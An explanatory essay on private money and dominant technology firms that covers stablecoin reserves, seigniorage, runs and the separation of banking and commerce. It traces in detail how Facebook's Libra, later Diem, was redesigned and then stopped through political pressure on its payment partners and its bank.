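# What Happens Politically When Dominant Technology Firms Try to Issue Private Money

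## What does it mean for a company to issue money?

Private money is money issued by a company rather than the state. Most of the money people spend is already private, because it consists of bank deposits, which are promises by banks. Large technology firms have tried to issue their own money or run the systems through which people pay each other, and governments have stopped, limited or absorbed these attempts. The best-known case is Libra, a digital currency that Facebook announced in 2019 and never launched. The issue has come up again because some companies that build AI systems now let their software start payments for users. A firm can move a lot of money without issuing any, and the two activities carry different risks and fall under different laws.

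### Public money, private money and par

Public money is a claim on the state. It consists of banknotes and the balances that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Private money is a claim on a private issuer that people use as money. Bank deposits are the most common kind today, and in the nineteenth century American banks also printed their own notes. The newest kind is the stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises a fixed value, usually one dollar, and holds assets, called the reserve, to pay anyone who wants their money back.

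A banknote, a bank deposit, a PayPal or Venmo balance and a cryptocurrency look much alike to the person spending them. In *Payment System Evolution and Money in the Digital Age*, published by the Federal Reserve, Cheng and Torregrossa (2022) argue that the difference between them is essentially legal. It depends on who, if anyone, backs the promise and under what rules. They put the central bank's own notes at one end of the range and, at the other, certain stablecoins whose holders have rights that are hard to predict.

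People treat a claim as money when they take it without checking it. In *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes this as acceptance with "no questions asked". It depends on the claim trading at par, or full face value, so that a one-dollar claim trades for exactly one dollar. A café owner who takes a card payment does not look up the accounts of the customer's bank. Before the Civil War, American shopkeepers often had to do something like that, because private banknotes traded at discounts that changed with news about the issuer.

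Bank deposits hold par even though banks must repay them on demand and lend the money out for years, so no bank could repay all its depositors at once. Money and Banking's *Why Private Money Needs a Central Bank* credits public arrangements for this. Supervisors limit the risks banks take, and deposit insurance gives most depositors little reason to rush to withdraw. The central bank lends to solvent banks that run short of cash. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the two banks settle in central bank balances, so neither is left holding a claim that the other might fail to honour. A stablecoin issuer that is not a bank does not automatically have any of these protections.

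### What an issuer does with a dollar

Suppose a household sends 100 dollars from its bank account to a stablecoin issuer, which creates 100 tokens in return. The issuer now owes 100 dollars and owns a 100-dollar bank deposit. It then uses the deposit to buy treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. In the BIS's version of this example, the issuer buys 75 dollars of bills from other financial firms and 25 dollars from banks, which leaves the banking system with 25 dollars less in deposits. Much of what remains now belongs to financial firms, which move their money faster than households do.

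The household can then pay a shop with the tokens, and the shop can pay its supplier, without changing the issuer's books. When someone redeems 100 tokens, the issuer sells a bill, pays out 100 dollars and cancels the tokens. Until then, the issuer keeps the interest on the bill.

Seigniorage is the issuer's income from this arrangement:

seigniorage = N × (r − h) − C

Here N is the value of tokens in circulation, r the yield on the reserve, h the rate the issuer pays to holders, and C the cost of running the system. With 10 billion dollars of tokens and a reserve yielding 4 per cent, the issuer collects 400 million dollars a year before costs. If it paid holders 1 per cent, it would keep 300 million. In the United States, the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law of July 2025, forbids issuers from paying holders interest, so h is zero and the issuer's profit depends mostly on the yield on short-term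 government debt.

The reserve income of Circle, the American company that issues the stablecoin USDC, follows the formula closely. In the third quarter of 2026, USDC in circulation averaged 73.3 billion dollars and the reserve earned 657.6 million, according to EconoTimes' *Circle Reports 8% Rise in Average USDC Circulation to $73.3 Billion* (2026). That is a return of about 3.5 per cent a year. Circulation had grown 8 per cent in twelve months, but reserve income fell 7.5 per cent because yields fell. The volume of USDC transfers rose 49 per cent to 13.9 trillion dollars over the same period, but volume does not enter the formula. Unlike a payment company, which typically charges for moving money, an issuer earns seigniorage on the money people hold.

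Costs take most of this income. Circle reported 2,747 million dollars of revenue and reserve income for 2025, of which 1,083 million remained after distribution costs, the sums it pays other companies to get USDC to users. It ended the year with a net loss of 70 million from continuing operations. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, received 908 million of the 1.01 billion dollars that Circle spent on distribution in 2024. Coinbase keeps all the reserve income on USDC held on its own platform and half of the rest (Payment Expert, 2026). At Circle's 2025 proportions, the 400 million dollars in the example above would leave the issuer about 158 million before it paid its staff.

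Some of an issuer's income comes at the state's expense, because when people swap banknotes for tokens, the issuer earns income that would have gone to the Federal Reserve and, through it, to the Treasury (Liang and Neiman, 2026, *Stablecoins After GENIUS*). The government recovers some of this if issuers buy its debt, since the extra demand can lower its borrowing costs.

### How a run begins

A run is a rush to redeem tokens before the reserve is exhausted. Suppose the same issuer has 10 billion dollars of tokens and no capital of its own, and its reserve falls 2 per cent in value, to 9.8 billion. It still pays a full dollar for each token redeemed, so once holders have redeemed 5 billion, 4.8 billion dollars are left for the other 5 billion tokens, or 96 cents each. After 9 billion, 80 cents are left for each token, and the holders of the last 200 million get nothing. A loss that would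 have been 2 per cent for everyone if shared falls entirely on the last to redeem, so each holder has good reason to go first. Doubt about the reserve is enough to start a run, even if the reserve turns out to be sound.

When an issuer has to raise cash quickly by selling assets in a falling market, each sale at a poor price widens the gap between what it holds and what it owes. If the issuer is large, its sales also push down prices for everyone else who holds the same assets, which is when a private company's trouble becomes a government's problem.

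Money market funds, which hold short-term debt and promise investors their dollar back on demand, have faced runs twice. In September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund fell below a dollar a share after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and investors pulled out of similar funds across the industry. Within days, the Treasury guaranteed fund shares and the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending. Money and Banking estimates that in March 2020 investors withdrew roughly 125 billion dollars in a single week from funds of this type that serve institutions, and the Federal Reserve stepped in again. The funds had no standing right to its help on either occasion.

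Zhang and Gorton (2023), in *Taming Wildcat Stablecoins*, argue that stablecoins face the same danger. They regard issuers as unregulated banks and conclude that circulating private money is a poor means of payment, because people do not always accept it at par and its issuers are open to runs. But they wrote before the GENIUS Act, and the comparison with money market funds also gives a mixed answer. In 2008 and 2020, investors fled from funds that held private debt into funds that held government debt, which took in more than a trillion dollars. A stablecoin issuer that holds only Treasury bills looks more like the government debt funds.

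Much therefore depends on what the reserve holds, and the issuer has an incentive to choose riskier, higher-yielding assets. One extra percentage point of yield on 10 billion dollars earns the issuer 100 million a year, while holders bear much of the loss in a run. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, made this point about incentives in a 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve. Legislators have responded by limiting reserve assets. Under the GENIUS Act, treasury securities in a reserve must mature within 93 days, as Liang and Neiman note. If interest rates jump by a full point, a 93-day bill loses about a quarter of one per cent of its value and a five-year bond more than 4 per cent. But the Act still permits bank deposits above the insurance limit, which Barr connected with the banking turmoil of March 2023, according to Payment Expert's *US official warns stablecoin reserves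 can include uninsured deposits* (2025).

Safe assets may not be enough for a stablecoin to become everyday money. Money and Banking strongly doubts that issuers outside the banking system will ever reach mainstream payments without central-bank support. Liang and Neiman think stablecoins could either grow substantially or languish as banks improve their own services. At the end of May 2026 the market was worth about 320 billion dollars, compared with trillions in bank deposits, and people used the tokens mainly to trade cryptocurrencies. Those figures come from the BIS, which is owned by central banks and is unlikely to be neutral about private rivals to their money, though its account of how runs work is standard economics.

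### Five steps from paying to issuing

Companies move into money gradually, and it helps to rank the steps by how much control each one gives the firm.

1. **Payment interface.** The company provides the button, app or assistant that starts a payment. The money stays in the user's bank or card account, and the company passes on an instruction.
2. **Wallet that holds balances.** Users leave money with the company and spend from there, as they do with PayPal or Venmo. The company can now block an account or hold up a withdrawal.
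3. **Payment network.** The company runs the system that carries payments between banks, shops and wallets. It decides who may join and what they pay. CHIPS, a private American network for large payments between banks, is an example, and even CHIPS settles its closing balances each day through the Federal Reserve.
4. **Issuer of money.** People hold and pass on the company's own promise. The company earns seigniorage and chooses the reserve assets, and it can freeze particular holdings, as stablecoin issuers have often done.
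5. **Setter of the unit of account.** Shops post prices and employers write contracts in a unit that the company defines.

The interface, the wallet and the network are payment functions because the company starts, approves or moves payments in money that someone else issued. Issuing money and setting the unit of account are monetary functions. The distinction is least clear for the wallet, because a wallet balance is already a company's promise. The wallet remains a payment function because people use it to send and receive ordinary dollars. If strangers began to pay one another with the promise itself, the wallet company would have become an issuer.

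Setting the unit of money is a much bigger step than issuing it. According to the BIS, dollar stablecoins make up 99.4 per cent of the value of all stablecoins pegged to an official currency. Their issuers create money but keep the dollar as its unit. Libra's first design went further by tying the coin to several currencies at once. A company that set the unit would weaken monetary sovereignty, a state's control over the money used in its territory and so over interest rates, emergency lending and sanctions. Governments outside the United States can have the same worry about dollar stablecoins, because they don't control the dollar.

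### The separation of banking and commerce

American law has long limited common ownership of banks and ordinary businesses, mainly through the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. Under the Act, any company that controls a bank becomes a "bank holding company". Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a company has control if it holds 25 per cent of any class of voting shares, can choose most of the board, or has a controlling influence in the Federal Reserve's judgment. Under the U.S. Code's *Interests in nonbanking organizations*, a bank holding company may not own or run other kinds of business, apart from listed exceptions such as stakes of up to 5 per cent. A retailer that bought an ordinary bank would have two years, plus any extension, to give up either the bank or its retail business.

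A bank here is an institution that has federal deposit insurance, or one that both takes deposits payable on demand and makes commercial loans. A company that issues tokens, buys treasury bills and makes no loans does not obviously meet either test. Congress dealt with such companies separately in the GENIUS Act.

Banking and commerce are kept separate partly because a bank owned by a shop has a reason to lend to the shop's customers even when they are poor risks. The shop books the sale, and the bank, with insured deposits, carries the loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Industrial Loan Companies and Fintech in Banking* (2019) sets out this concern and the worry that cheap insured funding would help a large firm crush competitors. Wilmarth and Marshall, in *Preserving the separation*, add that a captive bank would refuse loans to its parent's rivals, and that a technology company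 with a bank could use financial data to find customers in difficulty and sell them credit on bad terms. They also expect the government to rescue any such conglomerate once it was big enough. Marshall works for a lobby of small banks that would lose deposits to these firms, so the argument is self-interested, but the lending conflict exists either way.

Opponents of the rule reply that a company combining banking and commerce may know its customers' creditworthiness better than a bank does and can save them trouble and money. A 2026 white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes the separation between the two as already incomplete, with technology companies doing much of what banks do, and argues that regulators should police conduct instead of ownership.

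The largest loophole is the industrial bank, a state-chartered bank that can hold insured deposits without making its owner a bank holding company. Walmart applied for one in 2005 and gave up after a public outcry, and for years afterwards regulators approved few companies. Since January 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has conditionally approved insurance for four new industrial banks, according to Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026). Three of them belong to the carmakers Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. Wilmarth and Marshall had used a carmaker's bank as their example of an owner tempted into bad loans. Petrou had already concluded in *Say Bye Bye to the Banking Commerce Barrier* (2025) that commercial firms were in banking for good.

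### What a dominant platform adds

An ordinary issuer has to pay to reach holders, as Circle pays Coinbase. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could offer them a token at little extra cost. In the worked example, it would keep something closer to the full 400 million dollars instead of about 158 million. A widely used form of money also attracts more users, because sellers accept it when they expect other sellers to do the same. A newcomer's hardest task is therefore to get enough people to start at the same time.

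A platform that runs its own marketplace can skip much of that task by accepting the token at its own checkout and paying its sellers in it. It might begin with a closed-loop balance, which people load in advance and can spend only with the issuer or its partners, and open it up later. The platform also has the advantage of knowing what its users buy and often what they earn from selling, which helps it judge credit and detect fraud, but also favour its own products.

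None of these advantages makes the reserve safer. If people doubted the reserve's value, users of a platform's token would have the same reason to redeem early as users of any other token, and there would be many more of them, all reading the same news on the same app.

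## What did Facebook propose with Libra, and why did governments object?

Facebook had billions of users and two of the world's most popular messaging apps, which gave it major advantages in issuing money. It announced Libra on 18 June 2019 and said that people anywhere would be able to send it by phone. The Libra Association, the new body that was to run the currency, planned to launch it in the first half of 2020 (*Introducing Libra*, 2019). Finance ministers, central bankers and members of Congress began to object within weeks. In 2020 the association renamed the currency Diem and redesigned it in a way that met some of the objections but not others.

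### The June 2019 design

David Marcus, a former president of PayPal who led the project at Facebook, explained the design to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2019 (*Testimony of David Marcus*). A reserve of bank deposits and short-term government debt would match the coins in circulation one for one. The price of a coin would follow the value of that basket and would not be fixed in dollars or any other currency. Marcus named the dollar, the pound, the euro and the yen as basket currencies, and MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s digital currency project just got a lot less audacious* (2020) adds the Singapore dollar.

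Anyone who held Libra would therefore have taken on exchange-rate risk. If half the basket were in dollars and the dollar rose 10 per cent against all the other currencies, an American who had bought 100 dollars of Libra could sell it for only about 95. At the same hearing, Chris Brummer, a law professor at Georgetown University, complained in *99 Problems* (2019) that Facebook had not warned people of this. The project's founding white paper, Brummer noted, likened Libra to the euros Europeans use to buy coffee, but cafés do not set their prices in a basket of currencies.

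Only selected firms, called authorised resellers, would buy coins from the reserve and sell them back, in bulk. Everyone else would trade through exchanges and wallets. Payments would run on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and check. Members of the association would operate those computers at first, but the association hoped to move later to a "permissionless" system, which anyone could help run without approval.

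The Libra Association was a Swiss non-profit in Geneva with 28 prospective founding members, including Facebook, Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Uber, Spotify, Vodafone and the charity Mercy Corps. It hoped to have about 100 by the launch. Katharina Pistor's *Written Statement of Proposed Testimony* (2019) describes its voting rules. An investment of 10 million dollars bought one vote, and no founding member could hold more than one vote or 1 per cent of the total, whichever was greater. A two-thirds majority could change what the reserve held.

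Marcus stressed that Facebook would have a single vote, like every other member. Pistor, a Columbia law professor, expected it to be "first among equals" for some time. Facebook had recruited all the other members, and the first few to sign up would choose the managing director, who would oversee the reserve and the creation of coins.

Facebook would have owned one part of the system outright, a subsidiary called Calibra that was building a Libra wallet for Messenger, WhatsApp and a separate app. Other companies could build rival wallets but would have had to find their own users. Calibra would have given Facebook the payment interface and the wallet, while the association ran the network and issued the money. By defining the basket, the association would also have set a new unit of account.

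### Who would have earned the interest

Libra holders would have received no interest. According to Brummer's account of the white paper, income from the reserve would first cover running costs and then fund the system's growth. Any remainder would go as dividends to early investors, who held a separate instrument called the Libra Investment Token.

Libra's members could have earned large sums from interest on its reserve. Facebook had 2.4 billion users when it announced Libra, according to *Germany opposes Facebook’s Libra currency on grounds of State sovereignty* (Talmon, 2019). If each had kept 100 dollars in Libra, the reserve would have held 240 billion dollars. Short-term dollar debt then paid about 2 per cent, while euro and yen debt had negative yields. At an assumed average of 1 per cent, the reserve would have earned 2.4 billion dollars a year before costs. If 100 members had split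 this equally, each would have received 24 million dollars a year on a stake of 10 million.

That sum would still have been trivial for Facebook, which made 6.1 billion dollars of profit in one quarter of 2019, according to *Why Facebook's Libra hangs in limbo* in *Fortune* (Hackett, 2019). Facebook expected to gain in other ways. Marcus told Congress that the wallet would help the 90 million businesses on Facebook trade directly with its users. People would then spend more time there, and advertising revenue would rise. Hackett added that Calibra might one day make loans. Facebook would not have had to share these gains with the other members, as it would the seigniorage.

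### The case for Libra

Sending money abroad is slow and expensive, as the governments that opposed Libra admitted. In the summer of 2019, the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, asked a working group of officials to study stablecoins. In its October report, *Investigating the impact of global stablecoins* (2019), the G7 Working Group on Stablecoins said that 1.7 billion adults had no bank account or anything similar, and that 1.1 billion of them had a mobile phone. It also noted that in 2011 the G20 countries had set out to cut the cost to migrant workers of sending money home from 10 per cent of the amount to 5 per cent. In the G7's *Chair's Statement on Stablecoins* (2019), ministers and central bank governors said they would welcome anything that made such payments faster and cheaper.

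Marcus promised transfers at little or no cost to almost anyone with a smartphone. But the working group traced much of the cost of transfers to currency conversion and checks against money laundering, and a new token removes neither. The parent would still have had to pay someone to turn Libra into local money. Pistor found little in the published plans about how people who live on cash would get into the system. The parent would have saved the most where local shops accepted Libra directly, but this was also what worried central banks most, because Libra would then have been replacing the local currency.

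The defenders had a stronger argument about the reserve. Banks lend out most of what depositors give them, while Libra's issuer would have held assets to back every coin. "There's more money creation in a Baskin-Robbins gift card than in Libra," Marcus told Hackett. The comparison is fair on this point, but Libra would have lacked the public protections that banks have.

Libra had some official sympathy too. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, insisted that Libra would not happen unless regulators oversaw it properly. According to *How Regulators Nearly Killed Off Libra* (Smith, 2019), he also saw an advantage in the basket because it might make the world economy less dependent on the dollar.

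### From a basket to a dollar token

In April 2020 the Libra Association (2020) published a second white paper with four main changes. It would issue coins for single currencies, starting with some of the dollar, euro, pound and Singapore dollar, and back each with its own reserve in that currency. It would also build a system of checks against crime, drop the plan to become permissionless and strengthen the reserve. The original Libra coin would survive only as a fixed mixture of the others, which might include 0.50 of a dollar coin, 0.18 of a euro coin and 0.11 of a pound coin.

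The new rules required at least 80 per cent of the reserve to be in highly rated government debt with no more than three months left to run. The rest would be in cash, which the association would place overnight in funds that hold similar debt. The plan for the interest on the reserve also changed. The Libra Association's *Economics and the Reserve* (2020) lists its uses as running costs, low fees, a buffer against losses and the growth of the system, and no longer includes dividends to early investors. Holders of Libra would still have received no interest.

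The association renamed itself Diem on 1 December 2020. By then the plan was reportedly for a single coin, backed one for one by the dollar, that could launch as early as January 2021, according to Collyer Bristow's *G7 finance officials back need to regulate digital currencies* (2020). In eighteen months, the proposal had changed from a new world currency to a dollar stablecoin of the kind Circle already issued.

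### Monetary sovereignty

On 16 July 2019 Olaf Scholz, Germany's finance minister, objected that issuing a currency was a core element of sovereignty and did not belong in a private company's hands. France agreed, and on 13 September, after a meeting in Helsinki, the two countries' finance ministers issued a joint statement, which Talmon reproduces in full. They said that Facebook's plan had failed to convince them that it would deal properly with the risks, and that "no private entity can claim monetary power". They also conceded that international payments needed to improve, and asked banks and central banks to work on improving them.

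Taken literally, the principle would also rule out commercial banks, which issue private money. But a French bank promises to pay its depositors in euros, and the European Central Bank controls the interest rate on euros. Libra's first design had its own unit, which no central bank controlled.

The G7 Working Group on Stablecoins explained how Libra could weaken monetary policy in a country whose currency was not in Libra's basket. If residents moved a third of their savings into Libra, raising interest rates to slow inflation would not change the return on that third, so the policy would have less effect. If lenders began to make loans in Libra, the central bank would also lose influence over part of the country's borrowing. In a crisis, people could move out of the local currency on their phones within minutes, before the authorities had time to react. Something similar already happens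 where people adopt the dollar, but the group observed that a government in that position can at least discuss the problem with the United States. With a private currency, it would have no other state to talk to.

American politicians worried about the dollar. On 2 July 2019, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee (2019) asked Facebook to stop work on Libra and Calibra, which they wrote might create a financial system based in Switzerland and "intended to rival U.S. monetary policy and the dollar".

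The single-currency coins addressed much of governments' concern. A euro coin backed by a euro reserve leaves the European Central Bank's interest rates in force, and a dollar coin does not compete with the dollar. The association kept the mixed coin for countries without a coin of their own, but offered to let regulators, central banks or the International Monetary Fund control its mix of currencies. It also said it would require exchanges to obey local limits on moving money abroad.

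The final plan, for a single coin tied to the dollar, almost entirely removed the American objection but gave other countries a new reason to worry. Their citizens could have saved in dollars more easily, and the plan dropped the currency basket that Carney had liked. Smith reported that Robert Courtneidge, who ran a London law firm, had predicted in October 2019 that the United States would try to turn Libra into a digital dollar.

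France and Germany still objected after the April redesign. In September 2020 they joined Italy, Spain and the Netherlands in saying that no stablecoin should operate in the European Union until governments had settled the legal and supervisory problems (Kraemer and Nienaber, 2020, *European countries call for EU stablecoin regulation*). A well-regulated euro coin could in principle have met that condition. Scholz went further and wanted states to keep a monopoly on currency, whatever the coin was worth.

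### Runs and financial stability

The G7 Working Group on Stablecoins thought the bigger danger was size. A stablecoin launched to a platform's existing users could become important to the economies of several countries at once, before anyone had tested it, and its failure could then hurt more than its holders. The group concluded that "no global stablecoin project should begin operation" until its sponsors had dealt with the risks.

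The 240 billion dollars in the example above illustrates the officials' concern. A Libra reserve of that size would have been four times as large as the Reserve Primary Fund, which held roughly 60 billion dollars before the run of September 2008. It would have been nearly twice the 125 billion that investors pulled out of institutional funds in the worst week of March 2020. Most users might never have opened a wallet, though. If one in ten had held 100 dollars, the reserve would have been 24 billion, about a third of the USDC in circulation in the autumn of 2026. Facebook's reach made the larger figure possible, but nobody could say how likely it was.

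The working group described three ways the trouble could spread. Households would move money out of their bank accounts to buy coins, and some of it would return to banks as large deposits from the issuer, which cost banks more and are likely to be withdrawn faster than the savings of many small customers. If holders rushed to redeem their coins, the issuer's forced sales would hit bond markets. And because the coin would be easy to buy, it could speed up a run on a bank that people had begun to doubt.

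Brummer wrote that a run could be started by a fall in one of the basket currencies or by events unrelated to the reserve, such as a hack of the Calibra wallet or worries about Facebook's finances. He also doubted that the managers would keep the reserve safe, since the members' dividends depended on its yield. According to Smith, Yves Mersch, a member of the European Central Bank's board, asked who would support Libra if it ran short of cash. Libra had no lender of last resort and no deposit insurance.

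Pistor objected that Libra was unfair because its investors would profit from a public guarantee without paying for it. The reserve would be safe because governments insure deposits and stand behind their own debt. The objection seems too strong for the government debt, since anyone who buys a treasury bill profits from the state's credit in the same way and lends the state money in return. It would be much stronger if Libra grew so large that governments had to rescue it, and Pistor thought Libra could go quickly from "too small to care" to "too big to fail".

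The April 2020 reserve rules were a serious reply to governments' objections. They left the reserve with little risk from rising interest rates, and the association promised a capital buffer to absorb losses, though it had not settled the size. It also considered delaying redemptions in an emergency, or charging a fee to holders who wanted their money at once. Either measure would slow a run already under way. But a holder who expects a delay next week has a good reason to redeem today, and a coin that nobody can redeem on demand may not stay at par.

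The redesign could not provide a lender of last resort. The association hoped that central banks would one day hold its reserve assets directly, which would have made them safer, but that was for the central banks to decide. Although the reserve was now about as safe as a private issuer could make it, the number of holders posed the same danger as before.

### Money laundering

Steven Mnuchin, the United States treasury secretary, said he had told Libra's representatives plainly that they would have to meet American standards against money laundering. In October 2019 he thought they were "not up to par", Smith reported. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, told Hackett that Libra might well succeed in helping terrorists, drug dealers and tax evaders. Brummer pointed out that Calibra had registered with the authorities and would have to identify its customers, but that other companies could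 build wallets on the same network and Facebook had not explained who would police them.

The association answered this objection more fully than any other. It sorted the network's users into four groups. Dealers would have access first, along with regulated exchanges and wallet companies. Companies that the association had certified would come later, as would people who held coins without going through a company. The software would limit this last group's balances and payments. The association also planned a unit to watch for suspicious activity. By giving up the move to a permissionless system, it kept the power to decide who ran the network, so strangers could not take it over and remove the controls.

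These controls weakened the case for Libra. The association said that wallets not run by a company would help people without bank accounts, but then planned to give those people access last. Someone who cannot prove their identity to a bank may also be unable to prove it to a regulated wallet company.

### Privacy

Facebook had just been through several scandals over its handling of personal data, and critics did not want it to see what people bought too. Mersch said the people behind Libra were the same people who had had to explain those failures to lawmakers in the United States and Europe. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell also listed privacy among his concerns.

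Marcus responded to privacy concerns in July 2019 by saying that Calibra would keep its customers' financial data separate from the rest of Facebook and would not use it to target advertisements. He said the blockchain would show only the two parties' addresses, the amount and the time, and the association would hold no personal data. There were exceptions for fraud and legal duties, and Calibra could also share data with Facebook if the customer agreed. That last exception was wide, because a company that designs the sign-up screen has considerable influence over how many people agree.

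None of the four changes of April 2020 addressed privacy. The association said it was still evaluating ways to protect it, and the new monitoring for crime meant more surveillance of payments. Redesigning the coin could not have helped much, because the Calibra wallet would have gathered the same information about payments in ordinary dollars. The privacy objection was to Facebook handling payments, so it would have applied even if Facebook had never issued a coin.

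### A dominant platform with its own money

On the same day as the House Democrats' letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2019) published a letter to Congress and regulators that also asked for a halt, citing corporate power and competition among its concerns. The G7 Working Group on Stablecoins warned that a platform's reach and data could let the owners of such a system set the terms of access for everyone else. Brummer imagined a few members, such as Facebook, Uber and Lyft, requiring payment in Libra or giving steep discounts to customers who used it. Customers would then hold the coin because they needed it for apps they relied on, whatever they thought of the reserve.

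Some members of Congress wanted to ban projects like Libra. The House Financial Services Committee's *Keep Big Tech Out Of Finance Act* (2019), a draft bill, would have barred any "large platform utility" from being a financial institution, being affiliated with one, or running a digital asset meant for wide use as money. According to Hunton's *Congress Considers Keep Big Tech Out of Finance Act*, an early draft defined such a utility as a technology company whose main business was a marketplace or a platform that connects other people, and whose annual revenue was at least $25 billion, which Facebook's far exceeded.

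The bill would have extended the separation of banking and commerce to companies that the older law did not clearly cover. Its test was who issued the coin, so those companies could not have issued one tied to either a basket of currencies or the dollar, even with a perfect reserve.

Marcus argued that such a ban would protect existing payment companies from competition and leave American firms behind foreign ones. Patrick McHenry, the committee's senior Republican, dismissed his colleagues' fears about sovereignty as "hyperventilation" and said Congress should not legislate a business out of existence. Marcus and McHenry had a point about competition, since card networks and banks had done little to make foreign payments cheap. But a new payment service can compete with those firms without issuing its own money, and a platform that issues money may become harder to challenge than the firms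 it displaced.

The association mainly defended itself by pointing to its structure, in which each of its many members had one vote. This limited Facebook's power over the reserve and the rules, but not over the apps through which most people would have encountered the coin, and the April redesign left Calibra in place. When the name changed to Diem, Scholz called the change cosmetic. "A wolf in sheep's clothing is still a wolf," he said, as Escritt reported for Reuters in December 2020.

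Facebook might instead have met the objection by not issuing a coin and keeping only its Calibra wallet, which could have offered coins that other companies had issued and regulators had approved. Most of the cryptocurrency specialists Hackett interviewed in 2019 expected Calibra to add such coins. This change would have moved Facebook back from a monetary function to a payment function, although it would still have decided which coins billions of people saw first.

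## How was Libra stopped, and was the reason legal or political?

Officials stopped Libra by putting pressure on the companies it depended on, which were payment firms in 2019 and a bank in 2021. No legislature banned it, and no regulator formally refused it a licence. The law mattered mainly because no American statute set conditions for a stablecoin. The project therefore had no test it could pass, and officials could withhold their consent for whatever reasons they had, including concerns about risk and about Facebook itself.

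### The payment firms leave

Marcus sought the Treasury's support before the announcement. In spring 2019 he described the early designs to Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who answered, "I hate everything about this." Hackett attributes the remark to one unnamed person familiar with the conversation. If it is accurate, Libra had a powerful Republican opponent before Facebook published anything about it.

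Soon after the announcement on 18 June, Maxine Waters, the Democrat who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called for a moratorium. On 2 July she and four Democratic colleagues repeated the request in a letter, seeking time to hold hearings and consider legislation. They warned that Facebook might otherwise create a system that was "too big to fail", Digital Trends reported. The letter had no legal force, but it had some Republican sympathy. McHenry, the committee's senior Republican, had already urged Waters to hold hearings, according to Vanity Fair's *Congress Calls on an Immediate Moratorium on Zuckerberg's New Cryptocurrency*. On 10 July Powell called on Facebook to halt the project until it had dealt with the concerns, according to a news report listed in a House Financial Services Committee (2019) briefing memo. President Trump tweeted that Libra would have little "standing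 or dependability".

Marcus testified to the Senate banking committee on 16 July and to the House committee the next day. Neither hearing led to a law. The damage to Libra came in October, when the payment companies began to leave. PayPal withdrew on 4 October, partly because of pressure from regulators, according to Hackett.

Four days later, two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard and the online payment processor Stripe. In the letter to Visa, reproduced in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Brown Warn Payments Providers Of Risks With Libra Association*, they complained that Facebook had no clear plan for preventing crime or protecting consumers, and was leaving its regulated partners to work out how to obey the law. They noted that Facebook Messenger had accounted for 12 million of the previous year's 18.4 million reports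 of child sexual abuse images, and asked what would happen if encrypted messages came with anonymous payments. They warned that companies joining Libra could expect close scrutiny "not only on Libra-related payment activities, but on all payment activities".

Schatz and Brown were in the Senate minority and could not give orders to examiners. But both sat on the committee that oversees the financial regulators, and the companies had little to gain by defying them. Even in the earlier example, where every Facebook user held Libra, a member would have received only about $24 million a year, compared with Visa's 2019 revenue of about $23 billion.

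Visa, Mastercard and Stripe all withdrew on 11 October, three days after the senators' letters and less than four months after the announcement. Hackett reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the bookings, that they had booked rooms at the Geneva hotel where the association was to hold its founding meeting on 14 October, which suggests they changed their minds late. However, PayPal had left before the senators wrote, and Banking Dive reported that Visa had been supportive but noncommittal in its latest earnings call. The letters probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

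The online marketplaces eBay and Mercado Libre and the travel company Booking Holdings also left, reducing the number of prospective members from 28 to 21. Marcus thought the payment companies had made the right choice for their shareholders, since they could come back if regulators approved. On 23 October Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the House committee he did not know whether Libra would work. The association still had Uber, Spotify and Vodafone, but without the card networks it had lost its easiest route to ordinary shops.

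### The Swiss licence application

In April 2020 the association applied to FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator, for a licence to run a payment system using the redesigned coins. In its press release *Libra Association* (2020), FINMA left open the outcome and length of the process, and said it would impose extra requirements on any service that carried bank-like risks.

FINMA had been in contact with the Swiss National Bank and more than 20 foreign supervisors and central banks since its first dealings with Libra. The legal decision was Switzerland's, but the authorities that had objected to Libra could tell FINMA their views before it decided. The Libra Association had good reason to care about those views, because a Swiss licence would not have obliged any other country to allow the coin.

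On 12 May 2021 the association, now called Diem, withdrew its licence application. FINMA's *Diem withdraws licence application in Switzerland* (2021) describes the process as already at "an advanced stage" and explains that Diem wanted to start in the United States because its only coin was now a dollar coin. But Ortutay's Associated Press report, *Facebook-backed cryptocurrency plans U.S. launch for later this year* (2021), says Diem had so far been unable to get the licence. FINMA never announced a decision.

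### The plan to issue through Silvergate

Diem announced a new plan on the day it withdrew. Silvergate, a California bank that served cryptocurrency companies, would issue the coin and manage its reserve. A Diem subsidiary would run the payment network and register with the Treasury's financial crimes unit (Diem Association, *Diem Announces Partnership with Silvergate and Strategic Shift to the United States*, 2021). Facebook could still offer its wallet.

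Under this plan, the monetary function would have passed to a bank, while Diem and Facebook kept only payment functions.

The plan also gave American officials a new way to stop the project. The Federal Reserve was one of Silvergate's supervisors, because the bank was a member of the Federal Reserve System. It did not supervise issuers that were not banks, such as Circle. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, a former senior Treasury official, presented the move as bringing the project fully under American regulation, but it also made the launch depend on Silvergate's willingness to displease the Federal Reserve.

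The coin never launched. On 30 November 2021, after Facebook had renamed itself Meta, Harty (2021) reported in *Meta’s cryptocurrency boss, David Marcus, to leave company at year-end* that Marcus was leaving. On 25 January 2022, Baker, Hamilton and Kharif (2022) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg’s stablecoin ambitions unravel with Diem sale talks* that Diem was considering selling its assets to return money to investors. Six days later Diem sold its technology to Silvergate, which never launched the coin either.

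### How a supervisor can stop a bank without an order

A bank cannot easily operate without the goodwill of its supervisors. Examiners inspect its books and controls and give it a confidential rating, and a poor rating can hold up a merger or raise its deposit insurance premiums. They have a lot of discretion in judging whether its practices are "safe and sound". If a supervisor privately tells a bank that it dislikes a project, the bank has good reason to drop it even when no rule forbids it. Federal rules also generally prevent the bank from publishing what the supervisor told it.

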